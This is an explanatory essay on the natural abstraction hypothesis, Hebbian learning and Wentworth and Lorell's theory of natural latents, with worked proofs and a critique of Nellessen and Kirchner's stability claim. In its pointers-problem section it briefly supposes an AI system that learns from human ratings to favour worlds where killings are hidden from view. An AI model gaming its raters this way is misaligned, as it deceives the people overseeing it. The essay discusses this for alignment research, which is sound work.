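# Hebbian Learning and Natural Abstractions: Do Neural Networks Converge on Human-like Concepts?

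## The hypothesis, the learning rule and the argument that joins them

The natural abstraction hypothesis is that the structure of the physical world favours some ways of summarising it over others, so that very different minds, including humans and artificial neural networks, will end up with roughly the same concepts. John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want), gave the hypothesis its usual statement in 2021. Hebbian learning is a much older idea from neuroscience, in which the connection between two neurons grows stronger when both are active at the same time. In *Hebbian Natural Abstractions: Introduction*, the first of a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, Samuel Nellessen and Jan Kirchner (2022) proposed Hebbian learning as the mechanism by which brains come to hold natural abstractions.

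It is easy to mistake evidence on one of these three questions for evidence on another: whether neural networks resemble one another, whether they resemble us, and whether Hebbian learning is the reason. Two networks could represent a concept identically even if no human would recognise it, and a network could share our concepts for reasons unrelated to Hebbian learning.

### Two ways to change a weight

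An artificial neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight and adds up the results. The total is its activity. For example, a neuron might receive two numbers about a picture, one for how green it is and one for how leafy its texture is. If greenness is 1, leafiness is 2 and the weights are 0.2 and 0.4, the neuron's activity is 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1. A second neuron with weights 0.5 and −0.1 has an activity of 0.3 for the same picture. The pair (1, 0.3) is this two-neuron network's representation of the picture, meaning the pattern of activity that the picture produces. Real networks have many layers of such neurons, each layer feeding the next, and usually apply a simple non-linear function to the sums. Training is any procedure that changes the weights in response to examples.

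Gradient descent, the usual training procedure in AI, starts from a measure of error. Say the trainers want the first neuron to output 2 for a tree and 0 for anything else. Shown a cabbage, it outputs 1, which is too high by 1. Gradient descent changes each weight in the direction that lowers the error, and changes it more if its input was larger. With a step size of 0.1, the weights drop from 0.2 and 0.4 to 0.1 and 0.2. The neuron now outputs 0.5 for the same cabbage, which is closer to the target of 0.

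A Hebbian rule has no target. It multiplies the activity of the input by the activity of the neuron and adds a fraction of the product to the weight. With the same picture, starting weights and step size, the weights rise to 0.3 and 0.6, and the output for the cabbage rises to 1.5. These changes are the opposite of those made by gradient descent. But if the picture had shown a tree, the output of 1 would have been too low by 1, and gradient descent would have made exactly the Hebbian change. So on a given example, a connection's weight can change as it would under a Hebbian rule even if the network doesn't follow one.

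The deeper difference is the information each rule needs. In a network with many layers, the error appears only at the output, and the training algorithm has to carry it back through every later layer to work out how much each weight contributed, so a change to one connection depends on distant neurons. A Hebbian change depends only on the two neurons that the connection joins, which is a large part of its appeal as a model of biological learning.

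Hebbian learning is named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, whose book *The Organization of Behavior* introduced what neuroscientists now call the Hebb synapse, as Brown (2020) recounts in *Donald O. Hebb and the Organization of Behavior*. Under the plain rule, weights grow without limit, because higher weights produce a higher output, which raises the weights faster the next time. Working versions add a term that shrinks the weights.

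### Three claims, in a strong and a weak version

*Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021) divides the hypothesis into three claims. Abstractability is the claim that, for most physical systems, the information that matters far from the system fits into a summary much smaller than the system. Human-compatibility is the claim that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language. Convergence is the claim that a wide variety of cognitive systems learn approximately the same summaries.

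In a podcast interview the following year, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth illustrated abstractability with the water bottle beside him. The bottle contains roughly 10²⁴ particles, but six numbers give its position and orientation, and a few more describe the lid. Someone who wants to pick up the bottle needs those numbers and can ignore the particles.

*Natural Abstractions*, a long review of Wentworth's work by Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan (2023), uses the example of a mouse running from a cat to explain why different minds should settle on the same summary. The cat's position and direction have stable effects at a distance. The movement of each hair on the cat also has effects, but noise makes them unpredictable by the time they reach the mouse. A dog, a person or a robot that had to deal with the same cat would need the same two quantities, position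 and direction, whatever else it wanted.

Jenner and colleagues note that some version of abstractability is uncontentious, so the dispute is over the other two claims. They also separate convergence into several ideas. One system might track a spinning gear's speed and another its temperature, and both would still be drawing on a common set of abstractions. But a third system might track only a mixture of the two, say three parts speed to one part temperature, and a fourth a slightly different mixture. If nothing ruled such mixtures out, the possible concepts would form a continuum, and two minds could hold concepts that were nearly but never quite the same. Convergence therefore also requires the usable abstractions to be roughly discrete.

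Wentworth's best evidence for this is that babies learn what "apple" means from one or two examples. In the AXRP interview, he pointed out that there are so many possible rules for sorting one-megabyte images into apples and non-apples that brute-force learning would take around two to the power of a million examples. Babies must therefore start with a far shorter list of candidate concepts. That seems right, but the short list could come from the world or from the genes that all babies share. Jenner and colleagues make the general point that similarity between human minds is only weak evidence about all minds.

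People disagreed from the start about how much convergence to expect. In the comments under Wentworth's post, John Maxwell separated a "unique abstraction hypothesis" from a "useful abstraction hypothesis". In the first, stronger version, there is one natural set of abstractions, and people and AI systems will both arrive at it. In the weaker version, there is a limited set of useful abstractions, and different minds may learn different parts of it. Maxwell thought that rival scientific schools with different theories of the same phenomenon were evidence against the strong version. He was still optimistic about the weak one, because an AI system that learned enough useful abstractions would probably have ours among them, although somebody would then have to find them.

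Wentworth's own position falls between the two. In the same thread, he wrote that people on an equatorial island who have never met snow will have no concept of it, so not every mind uses every abstraction. But two people who both have an intuitive notion of snow will not have notions that are almost identical and yet different. This reply accounts well for concepts that a mind lacks for want of experience, but less well for an example that Kaj Sotala raised there. Traditional Polynesian navigators steer by imagining a reference island and following its position against the stars. Western anthropologists struggled to understand the navigators' descriptions, and the navigators had as much trouble with a bird's-eye map. Both groups know the sea, but their tools and methods differ, and so do their concepts of where a boat is. Since human brains are nearly the same, the example is a problem for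 the strong version, but not much of one for the weak version.

### Pointing at a tree

Alignment researchers care about this because of what they call the pointers problem. Nellessen and Kirchner introduce it with an imaginary conversation in which a person tries to explain to a very capable AI system that people value trees. The person points to some trees in the garden. The AI system assumes the person means those particular trees and proposes to record how their molecules are arranged. The person explains that other trees count too, and that people value the idea behind the trees, not their molecules. They go next door to look at more examples, and one of the neighbour's trees turns out to be papier-mâché. The person has to add that people can be wrong about what is a tree, and that what matters is real trees, not people's mental picture of them. The AI system asks how it is supposed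 to know the relation between the mental picture and the real trees.

Describing a tree to the AI system in terms of molecules is too low-level, since nobody who values trees values a list of atomic positions. Describing it as whatever people *believe* to be a tree also fails, because a convincing papier-mâché tree would count. The person values something that exists as a concept in a human head, but wants the AI system to act on something outside that head.

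Wentworth had stated the general problem two years earlier in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). In his terms, a tree is a latent variable, meaning a quantity in a person's model of the world that the person infers and never observes directly. The problem is to say which features of the world, or of another mind's model, correspond to that variable. There may be none, since somebody may sincerely value the happiness of ghosts. Asking people to rate outcomes doesn't solve the problem. If an AI system shows them pictures of possible worlds, they will mark down a world with mass graves in the news but not one where the killing is hidden, and the system will learn from their ratings that people prefer atrocities to go unreported.

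If the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, part of this problem goes away. "Tree" would refer to a pattern that the AI system had already learned on its own, and a few examples would be enough to show which pattern a person meant. Nellessen and Kirchner observe that people seldom misunderstand each other about trees, because our concepts are roughly alike and each listener fills in what the speaker leaves out. They infer that an AI system which derives its concepts as we do "might have a much easier time understanding what we mean". "Tree" is a favorable example, though, since most preliterate cultures have a word for it but most lack one for "plant" or "animal", according to a commenter under their post.

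### The argument in five steps

How would Hebbian learning get anyone from brains to legible machines? Nellessen and Kirchner never set the argument out as a list. The following is a reconstruction of what it would have to be:

1. Brains learn largely by Hebbian rules.
2. Hebbian rules extract the structure that a neuron's inputs share.
3. That shared structure is what the hypothesis calls natural abstractions.
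4. Artificial networks extract the same structure.
5. So the concepts of artificial networks will be legible to us: a person will be able to state what a concept means and use the statement to predict when it is active in the network.

The sequence argues mainly for the first three steps. Its stated goals concern abstractions in biological brains and the implications of finding them there. It makes no claim about AI stronger than the "might" above.

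Step 1 has little support. In the second post, *Hebbian Natural Abstractions: Mathematical Foundations* (2022), Nellessen and Kirchner describe the rule as one that brains "(presumably)" use, and in the introduction they call their model plausible but imperfect. *Hebbian learning the local structure of language* (Eugenio, 2025) opens by stating without qualification that learning in the brain is local, unsupervised and Hebbian, but this is a starting assumption for a model of language and adds no evidence. Step 2 is much better supported, since it rests on standard mathematics. Step 3 needs its own argument, because what a Hebbian neuron extracts depends on how its inputs vary together, whereas Wentworth defines an abstraction by what helps to predict things far away. The argument has to show that the two coincide.

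Step 4 is the first doubtful step, because engineers train nearly all important artificial networks by gradient descent rather than Hebbian learning. *Mathematical Foundations* connects the two only by remarking that a term which shrinks weights also helps in training deep networks. Wentworth does expect to find natural abstractions inside neural networks, but for a different reason. In the AXRP interview he treats gradient descent as a form of selection, comparable to evolution, and suspects that selection favours solutions that still work when the weights or the data change a little. He says good performance alone would not guarantee natural abstractions, because a network could in principle scramble everything on the way in, unscramble it on the way out, and perform perfectly with only noise in between.

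If Wentworth is right about this, step 4 can be true even if Hebbian learning has nothing to do with it. The world would push brains and machines towards the same concepts by separate routes, and Hebbian learning would explain only the human side. For it to explain both sides, gradient descent would have to have a Hebbian effect, which is a different claim and needs different evidence.

Step 5 does not follow automatically from step 4 either. In the comments under his 2021 post, Wentworth gives the example of the DNA that trees share. It carries information about trees everywhere, so it qualifies as a natural abstraction, but it is far too large for anyone to hold in mind. People can refer to it and reason about it without spelling it out. An AI system with more capacity than a brain might use many such concepts.

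Nine cases bear on different parts of the argument. Wentworth and David Lorell's theorem about natural latents, their formal candidate for a natural abstraction, tests convergence because it concerns when two minds must share a concept. Nellessen and Kirchner's derivation tests step 2 and shows how far it goes towards establishing step 3. Experiments with Hebbian networks on images test whether step 2 yields recognisable features from real data. Studies of networks that look Hebbian after gradient descent test whether Hebbian learning could account for step 4. Measurements made for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the proposal that increasingly capable models converge on a shared model of reality, test convergence among machines. Comparisons of the features inside language models test the same claim one concept at a time. Comparisons of networks with human perception and brain activity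 test human-compatibility. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess without any human games, tests step 5 where the network could not have copied its concepts from people. Human values test the limits of the hypothesis, since what counts as good, unlike what counts as a tree, may depend on who is asking.

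## Natural latents: when two minds must share a concept

Saying whether different minds converge on the same concepts requires first defining the kind of concept they should converge on. Wentworth's first attempt relied on distance. *The Telephone Theorem* (2021) models the world as a game of telephone, in which players whisper a message down a line. For example, a spinning gear surrounded by nested layers of air affects each layer only through the layer inside it. The amount of information about the gear can stay the same or fall from one layer to the next, but it can't rise or drop below zero, so it must eventually level off. After that, each layer passes on all the information it has about the gear. In the limit of infinite distance, every piece of information about the gear either survives perfectly or is lost, and Wentworth identified abstractions with the information that survives.

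Information that travels this well ends up in many places. In an example from Jenner and colleagues, anyone can estimate the gear's speed of rotation from any small patch of the metal, given the average velocity of the atoms there and the distance to the axis. But a patch on the far side of the gear gives no information about a single atom's velocity. Wentworth therefore began to define abstractions by redundancy instead of distance, and he kept that idea in his later work with Lorell.

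### The two conditions

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, start from two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and an inferred quantity, or latent variable, L. They call L a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: for anyone who knows L, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so seeing X₁ no longer helps to predict X₂.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone is enough to work out L, and so is X₂ alone.

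The standard example of a natural latent is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. Suppose two chunks of the gas are far apart and each contains a vast number of molecules. You can get the same temperature from either chunk alone, so temperature satisfies the redundancy condition. It also satisfies the mediation condition, because once you know the temperature, you can't learn anything more about the motions in one chunk from the exact motions in the other.

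Mediation requires L to include everything the two parts have in common, and redundancy excludes everything else. An earlier post, *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, gives a simpler example in which Alice draws random green and purple lines. She sends only the green ones to Bob, who adds random purple lines of his own. The two pictures share the green lines and nothing else.

### Why the other mind must have the concept

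The central theorem concerns a variable L that meets redundancy and any other variable M that meets mediation. It says that M determines L. When both conditions hold exactly and L has a finite list of possible values, the proof is short:

1. Fix a value of M. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are now independent.
2. Let A be the value of L worked out from X₁, and B the value worked out from X₂. Since A depends only on X₁ and B only on X₂, A and B are independent too.
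3. But A and B are both equal to L, so they always equal each other.
4. Suppose that L takes some particular value with probability p. Because A and B are independent, they both take that value with probability p × p. Because they are always equal, they both take it with probability p. So p = p², which is true only if p is 0 or 1.
5. With M fixed, then, L has a single possible value. Anyone who knows M can work out L.

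Suppose that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but explain them with different internal variables. Bob's variable can be anything that accounts for all the dependence between X₁ and X₂. If Alice's variable is a natural latent, it satisfies redundancy, and Bob's satisfies mediation, so his determines hers. Alice can be sure of this without knowing anything else about how Bob thinks. If both variables are natural latents, each determines the other, so they represent the same concept.

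If only Alice's variable is natural, the result is weaker. Bob's variable contains her concept, but he may never use it. For example, his variable could be the position and velocity of every molecule in one chunk of the gas. Given this variable, the two chunks are trivially independent, because it already includes everything about one of them. Bob could calculate the temperature from it, but he may never have done so.

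Alice can have this assurance only if her variable is a natural latent. For all she knows, Bob's variable is X₁ itself or X₂ itself. His variable determines hers in both cases only if hers can be worked out from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

### When the conditions hold only roughly

Real concepts rarely meet the conditions exactly. For example, one chunk of gas gives an excellent but inexact estimate of the temperature. Wentworth and Lorell therefore measure in bits how far a variable falls short of the conditions. A fair coin toss carries one bit of uncertainty, which drops to zero once the result is known. The error ε_med is the number of bits that X₁ and X₂ still share for someone who knows M, and ε_red is the most uncertainty about L that remains for someone who knows only X₁ or only X₂. Someone who knows M then has at most ε_med + 2ε_red bits of uncertainty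 about L. If both errors are zero, M determines L completely, as in the exact theorem.

Wentworth and Lorell's worked example is a coin of unknown bias, with every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely before the first toss. Carol tosses it 1,000 times, then another 1,000, and notes which side came up more often in each run. The two runs are X₁ and X₂, M is the bias, and L is the majority side in the first run. The bias is all that connects the runs, so ε_med is 0. The first run determines L exactly, and the second does too unless the coin is close to fair. They calculate that the second run leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about L.

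A rough check gives nearly the same number. A thousand tosses estimate the bias to within about 0.03, so the majority side is in real doubt only if the bias lies within 0.03 of a half. The chance of that is about 6%, and the uncertainty is then roughly one bit, so on average it is about 0.06 bits. By the theorem, anyone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority side.

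Neither variable is quite a natural latent, though. "Mostly heads" doesn't capture the fact that a coin that lands heads 90% of the time in one run will do about the same in the next. The exact bias does, but a run of 1,000 tosses isn't enough to determine it to the tenth decimal place. A rounded bias is a better candidate. Finer rounding explains more of what the runs have in common, but recovering the rounded bias from a single run then takes more tosses.

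Some systems have no natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell show that an exact one exists only if X₁ and X₂ are independent given some quantity that can be calculated from either one alone. Suppose that two clerks each copy the same yes-or-no answer from a form, which is then lost. Yes and no are equally likely, and each clerk gets the answer wrong one time in ten. The two copies usually match, so they are not independent. But all four combinations of copies can occur, so the only quantity that can be calculated from either copy alone is a constant. Conditioning on a constant doesn't make the copies independent, so they have no exact natural latent.

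The true answer explains it, but nobody can recover the true answer from one copy. One copy leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the true answer, so the theorem guarantees only that another agent's variable leaves no more than 0.94 of the original one bit. Two agents can differ here. Alice may believe in a true answer behind both copies, while Bob treats the second copy as an unreliable version of the first, wrong 18% of the time. They make identical predictions about the copies, but Bob's model doesn't determine what was on the form.

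With a thousand such clerks in each of two offices, the difficulty would disappear, because a majority vote in either office would almost always recover the answer. Natural latents therefore depend on each part containing enough evidence to determine the shared quantity. This is encouraging for "tree", since the world has many trees, each with many leaves and branches, but less so for concepts that people infer from a few noisy clues.

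### What the critics asked for

Jenner and colleagues wrote their review in 2023, two years before the paper with Lorell, and Wentworth replied to it point by point. They objected, among other things, that the definitions depend on how somebody chooses to divide the world into variables. Suppose two particles on a line are always on the same side of zero. If the variables are their positions, either one reveals the side, so the side is redundant information. But a physicist could equally well describe the same particles by their centre of mass and separation. Then only the centre of mass reveals the side, so the side is no longer redundant.

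Wentworth answered that the physical world has a strongly preferred division, because causes act locally and no eye or camera delivers data that blend five distant places. A mind can describe each place however it likes without changing what the places have in common. One reviewer remained sceptical, because physicists find it reasonable to describe a large number of particles by their centre of mass, and because many overlapping local changes of description can add up to one that isn't local.

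Wentworth's answer seems good enough for gears and trees. But instead of deriving the division from physics in the 2025 paper, Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob agree on one. The agents need to agree on only a single division into two parts, and they can disagree about other observations. This assumption is mild for two animals in the same garden, but stronger for a person who sees the garden and a system that has only read about gardens.

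Jenner and colleagues also objected that theorems about infinite distance have little to do with ordinary concepts. A gear's speed matters to someone standing a few feet away, but noise would wipe out information about the speed long before it reached another galaxy, so the speed doesn't count as an abstraction in the limit. Wentworth agreed completely, and later admitted that the finite case was harder than he had expected.

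Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the same main complaint in his own review of Wentworth's work, published that month. He shared Wentworth's hope, and illustrated it with a gas. Suppose somebody wants to predict one molecule's velocity after a long time. Short of a perfect simulation, the best possible prediction is a standard distribution that depends only on the average energy. A superintelligence can do no better, so it has to use energy or something equivalent. The hope is that "window" and "tree" are a little like energy in this respect. But when Soares examined a theorem about redundant information, he found that it held only for infinitely many variables and had no useful finite version. He considered this fatal because the world contains only finitely many windows.

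Wentworth and Lorell have answered the objection with a theorem that covers two parts of finite size and bounds the error. The bound weakens as the number of parts grows, so they recommend grouping the data, for example by treating 1,000 rolls of a die as two batches of 500.

Soares also complained that one of Wentworth's earlier results assumed that a small summary of the data existed, when the existence of such summaries was what needed explaining. The result only derived the mathematical form that the data must have if there is such a summary. Wentworth accepted that this was a big gap, and the 2025 paper hasn't closed it. The paper gives the exact condition for a natural latent to exist, but no general reason why so much of the world should satisfy it. Soares guessed that any definition loose enough to include windows would admit a great many natural abstractions, and that a mind's design,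 training and goals would determine which of them it used. If he is right, only the weak version of the hypothesis survives.

A further criticism is that the form in which a mind stores a concept matters, but information theory takes no account of how hard a calculation is. Jenner and colleagues give the example of a one-way permutation, which scrambles data easily but is practically impossible to reverse. The scrambled data contain all the original information, but nobody can use it. Wentworth agreed and said this problem had been his main focus for the previous month. The 2025 theorem does not solve it. The theorem guarantees that Alice's concept follows from Bob's variable, but the calculation could take longer than the age of the universe, so the guarantee may not help anybody find "tree" inside an AI system.

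Jenner and colleagues also worried that Wentworth had run no major experiments almost two years after announcing the project, although he regarded the hypothesis as mainly an empirical claim. He replied that he had made some simple checks on small networks that read handwritten digits, and that he was trying to find the right answers quickly rather than build a defensible case. He added that, for the details still in doubt, it was hard to know whether an experiment measured the right thing. That is a fair reason to do theory first, but the 2025 paper contains no new experiment either, and its only numerical result is the coin calculation.

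### Dividing a shared concept into pieces

Even an exact natural latent may combine several concepts. Each patch of a hot, spinning gear reveals both the speed and the temperature, so the natural latent over two patches is the pair. By the theorem, Bob's variable determines that pair, but Bob and Alice can still think in different mixtures of the two. Jenner and colleagues pointed out that the mathematics defined all the redundant information as a whole, without dividing it into discrete concepts. They also noted that no theorem showed the summary to be small, although Wentworth had called this claim "basically proven". He conceded that he had been overexcited. The 2025 paper proves that a natural latent is the smallest variable that satisfies the mediation condition, but that variable may still be very large.

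Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, goes further on the question of pieces. Abram Demski's *Condensation*, which introduced the theory to LessWrong readers, describes its goals and methods as similar to those of natural latents. In the theory, an agent explains a collection of observations with many latent variables, each contributing to one or more observations. The explanation's score for any group of observations is the sum of the information in each latent variable that contributes to that group. This sum can never be less than the information in the group itself, and a perfect condensation reaches that minimum for every group.

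A LessWrong post, *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents*, applies the score to 36 points on a plane that fall into four clusters, arranged in two pairs. A model that predicts each point from all the earlier ones scores badly, because it needs the whole sequence to describe just the last few points. A model with separate variables for the centre of each cluster, the centre of each pair and the shape that all the clusters share scores much better. It isn't perfect, because a few points don't exactly determine the centre of their cluster.

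If two agents both have perfect condensations, their concepts correspond piece by piece. Each latent variable follows from its counterpart in the other agent's model together with the variables that contribute to the same observations and to others. The post shows that the agreement between two natural latents is a special case of this result. Suppose the hot machine that contains the gear also contains a stationary bolt. The temperature contributes to observations of both the gear and the bolt, but the speed contributes only to those of the gear. Two perfect condensations would therefore have to agree on temperature by itself, and on speed once the temperature is known. So condensation can separate concepts if they apply to different things. It doesn't help choose the variables, because, as Demski observes in *Condensation and Relevance*, both theories begin by assuming that the agents agree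 on a few given ones.

### Whether a learner would find it

A later reviewer of the post by Jenner and colleagues thought the whole approach needed more learning theory. If all minds are supposed to learn the same abstractions, researchers need to work out which abstractions a mind can learn from limited examples and computation.

It is easy to construct an artificial case in which a natural latent exists but no feasible learning process would find it. Suppose two radio stations broadcast the same message, each encrypted with its own public key and its own random padding. Each broadcast determines the message, because only one message could have produced it. Given the message, the two broadcasts are independent, so the message is an exact natural latent. But to a listener without the decryption keys, both broadcasts sound like noise, so the listener would never learn to make the correct joint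 predictions that the theorem assumes.

Wentworth and Lorell give two intuitive reasons to expect systems to learn natural latents. A system that can use only limited information to make its predictions should tend to keep the smallest variable that is sufficient for them, and if a natural latent exists, it is that variable. A system that has to work even when some of its inputs fail should tend to track whatever it can recover from many of them. Neither reason refers to a particular rule for changing weights. But whether a brain or an artificial network learns the natural latents in its surroundings depends on that rule, and a Hebbian neuron may or may not find the cause that its inputs share.

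## The derivation by Nellessen and Kirchner: what a Hebbian neuron extracts

Nellessen and Kirchner's second post derives which input features a Hebbian neuron learns to respond to. They stress that the mathematics is introductory textbook material in computational neuroscience and only a first-order approximation to the brain. They hoped to add the connection to natural abstractions.

Nellessen and Kirchner consider two arrangements that occur throughout the brain. In a feedforward circuit, many neurons in one layer connect to a single neuron in the next. In a recurrent circuit, the neurons within a layer connect to one another. They describe the senses as feeding a hierarchy of such layers, with more abstract information higher up. They acknowledge in a footnote that this picture leaves out feedback from higher layers to lower ones and the mixing of different senses.

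### One neuron with many inputs

Call the inputs x₁, x₂ and so on up to xₙ, and their weights w₁ to wₙ. The neuron's output is the weighted sum:

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

To keep the algebra simple, measure each input from its own average, so that a positive value means "more active than usual". The learning rule is then:

change in wᵢ is proportional to xᵢy − ρwᵢ

The first term is the Hebbian one. The second is weight decay, which shrinks every weight in the same proportion at each step. The constant ρ (rho) sets how fast. The derivation has three steps:

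1. Replace y in the rule by the weighted sum. The Hebbian term for wᵢ becomes w₁x₁xᵢ + w₂x₂xᵢ + … + wₙxₙxᵢ.
2. Average over many inputs. If the weights change much more slowly than the inputs, they are nearly constant during the averaging, so only the products xⱼxᵢ need to be averaged. The average of xⱼxᵢ is the covariance of the two inputs, which is positive if they tend to be high together. The covariance matrix C is the table of all these averages. The average change in the weights is therefore proportional to Cw − ρw.
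3. Suppose that learning has finished and the weights no longer change on average. Then Cw = ρw.

Multiplying a list of weights by a matrix usually changes its direction. If only its length changes, the list is an eigenvector of the matrix, and the factor by which the length changes is the eigenvalue. Step 3 therefore means that w is an eigenvector of C with eigenvalue ρ. Nellessen and Kirchner cite Erkki Oja's work for the further claim that w is the eigenvector with the *largest* eigenvalue. That eigenvector is the first principal component, the direction in which the inputs vary most.

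For example, suppose two inputs each have variance 2, and their covariance is 1. Then C = [[2, 1], [1, 2]]. Multiplying the weights (1, 1) by C gives (3, 3), so (1, 1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 3. Multiplying (1, −1) by C gives (1, −1) again, so its eigenvalue is 1. The inputs vary most by rising and falling together, so the neuron should end up with equal weights.

*Perceptual Neural Organization* (Linsker, 1990), a review by an IBM researcher, explains this with an analogy. A committee's recommendation is the average of its members' opinions, weighted by their votes. Members gain votes if they consistently agree with the committee and lose votes if they consistently disagree. At first the votes are random, so the opinions mostly cancel and the recommendations are weak. Later the powerful members tend to agree with one another, so the committee more often takes strong positions in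 either direction. The equivalent in a neuron is an output with high variance.

### Does weight decay make the rule stable?

Nellessen and Kirchner list stability as one of the advantages of their rule. The derivation depends on it, because step 3 assumes that the weights settle. But Cw = ρw has a nonzero solution only if ρ equals one of the eigenvalues of C. In the example, ρ would have to be exactly 3 or 1. For any other value, only zero weights stay constant on average.

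With a suitable unit of time, the part of w along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ grows at a rate of λ − ρ. Suppose the weights start at (1, 0), which is half of (1, 1) plus half of (1, −1). If ρ is 2, the part along (1, 1) grows at a rate of 1 and the part along (1, −1) shrinks at a rate of 1. If ρ is 4, both parts shrink, the first at a rate of 1 and the second at a rate of 3.

| Time | Weights if ρ = 2 | Weights if ρ = 4 | Second weight ÷ first, in both cases |
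|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 |
| 1 | (1.54, 1.18) | (0.21, 0.16) | 0.76 |
| 3 | (10.07, 10.02) | (0.025, 0.025) | 0.995 |
| 5 | (74.2, 74.2) | (0.003, 0.003) | 1.00 |

So the weights grow without limit if ρ is below the top eigenvalue and shrink to zero if it is above. The last column is the same for both values of ρ because decay shrinks all the weights in the same proportion, which doesn't change their direction. In both cases the direction tends to the first principal component, as Nellessen and Kirchner say, but they are wrong that linear decay makes the rule stable.

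This is because growth and decay are both proportional to the weights. Doubling the weights doubles both terms, so if growth is faster than decay at one length, it is faster at every length. Teaching notes from MIT give a short proof that the weights always grow under the plain rule. The squared length of the weights changes at a rate proportional to the squared output, which can't be negative.

Nellessen and Kirchner support their claim with a simulation of 250 steps at a learning rate of 0.1. The weights exploded under the plain rule and were "relatively stable" with decay. But the run covers only 25 units of time, so if ρ were within 0.02 of the top eigenvalue, the weights would change by less than a factor of two. If ρ were higher, they would shrink towards zero. Either result could look like stability on a graph. A well-chosen ρ wouldn't keep a real neuron's weights stable for long,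 because the eigenvalues depend on the inputs, which would change when someone walked out of a dim room into sunlight.

### Oja's repair

A rule without this problem had existed for forty years. Oja (1982), in *A Simplified Neuron Model as a Principal Component Analyzer*, began with a neuron that makes a Hebbian change and then divides all its weights by their overall length, so that their squares always add up to 1. He showed that for a small step size γ (gamma), this is almost the same as a simpler rule with no division:

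change in wᵢ = γy(xᵢ − ywᵢ)

The right-hand side multiplies out to γ(xᵢy − y²wᵢ), which is Nellessen and Kirchner's rule with y² in place of the constant ρ. As Oja remarked, the forgetting becomes stronger when the neuron responds more strongly. Growth is still proportional to the length of the weight vector, but decay is now proportional to the cube of that length. The weight vector therefore grows when its length is below 1 and shrinks when it is above 1.

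On average, y² is the variance of the output. Once the weights lie along the first principal component and have length 1, that variance equals the top eigenvalue. So the decay automatically adjusts to the one value at which the principal component is stable, even if the inputs change.

Two steps with the same covariance matrix show the adjustment. Start from (1, 0) again, set γ to 0.1, and use the average changes:

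- At (1, 0), Cw is (2, 1) and the variance of the output is 2. The change is 0.1 × [(2, 1) − 2 × (1, 0)] = (0, 0.1), so the weights become (1, 0.1).
- At (1, 0.1), Cw is (2.1, 1.2) and the variance of the output is 2.22. The change is 0.1 × [(2.1, 1.2) − 2.22 × (1, 0.1)], or about (−0.012, 0.098), so the weights become (0.988, 0.198).

The second weight is rising toward the first, which has begun to fall. After about thirty steps, both are close to 0.71, so the weight vector is close to the first principal component with length 1. Linear decay with ρ = 2 makes the same first step, because the variance of the output happens to be 2 at the starting weights. Its second step leads to (1.01, 0.2), and both weights keep growing after that.

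Oja showed that the averaged rule converges to the first principal component if the largest eigenvalue is not tied with another and the initial weights are not exactly perpendicular to its eigenvector. The proof compares the part of w along any other eigenvector with the part along the top one. Their ratio shrinks at a rate equal to the difference between the two eigenvalues, so eventually only the part along the top eigenvector remains. The weights converge to the component or its negative, depending on which side they start from. When the inputs arrive one at a time, exact convergence also requires the step size to decrease towards zero, though a small constant step comes close.

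The repaired rule is still local, since the other weights affect wᵢ only through the output y, which is available at the neuron. Oja suggested that competition between connections for a limited supply of receptor molecules or energy could produce the normalisation. Nellessen and Kirchner mention his rule in a footnote as one of several alternatives, and say their results can be derived from other rules too. If their neuron uses Oja's rule, the claim that Hebbian learning extracts structure common to its inputs has a sound basis, at least for one linear neuron.

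One neuron learns only one direction, though. A thousand neurons that received the same inputs and followed the same rule would all learn the same component, apart from its sign. Oja left out connections between neighbouring neurons. In many models, neurons inhibit one another through these connections, which makes their responses differ.

### Connections within a layer

For a recurrent circuit, Nellessen and Kirchner apply the rule to the connection between neurons i and j of the same layer:

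change in wᵢⱼ is proportional to xᵢxⱼ − ρwᵢⱼ

When the average change is zero, wᵢⱼ equals the average of xᵢxⱼ divided by ρ. In matrix form, W = C/ρ, so the table of connections W is a scaled copy of the covariance matrix C.

This derivation assumes that the layer's activity comes almost entirely from the layer below. The Hebbian term then doesn't depend on the recurrent weights, and linear decay makes the rule stable for any value of ρ. Decay outpaces growth only when a weight is above its final value, so the weight always moves toward that value.

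With the same C and ρ = 4, the recurrent connections are W = [[0.5, 0.25], [0.25, 0.5]]. If both neurons are active together, in the pattern (1, 1), the connections feed back (0.75, 0.75). If one is above its average and the other below, in the pattern (1, −1), they feed back (0.25, −0.25). So the feedback is three times as strong for activity the neurons share. Nellessen and Kirchner conclude that the circuit will amplify signals present in several input streams and suppress the rest, which are probably spurious.

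"Suppress" is too strong, since the pattern (1, −1) also receives positive feedback, only less of it. A bigger problem is that the conclusion is in tension with the assumption. If the feedback does add to the neurons' activity, the shared pattern returns at 0.75 of its strength, then at 0.75², and so on, for a total of four times the original activity. Its variance is then sixteen times as large, so the Hebbian term would push the weights far above C/ρ, and the activity would grow without limit. The result therefore holds only while the recurrent connections are too weak to change the activity much, which also means they can't amplify the shared pattern much.

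Nellessen and Kirchner defend the assumption by citing experiments in which sensory stimulation dominated neural activity. They add that recurrent connections matter more when there is no stimulation. Their formula may therefore describe how the connections form while an animal is looking at something. The amplification may matter mostly at other times, which the post doesn't model.

### From variance to information

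Nellessen and Kirchner promised that later posts would connect principal components, which are about variance, to natural abstractions, which are about information. They planned to do this through mutual information, the number of bits that two quantities share, and called the connection crucial to understanding how natural abstractions could arise in the brain.

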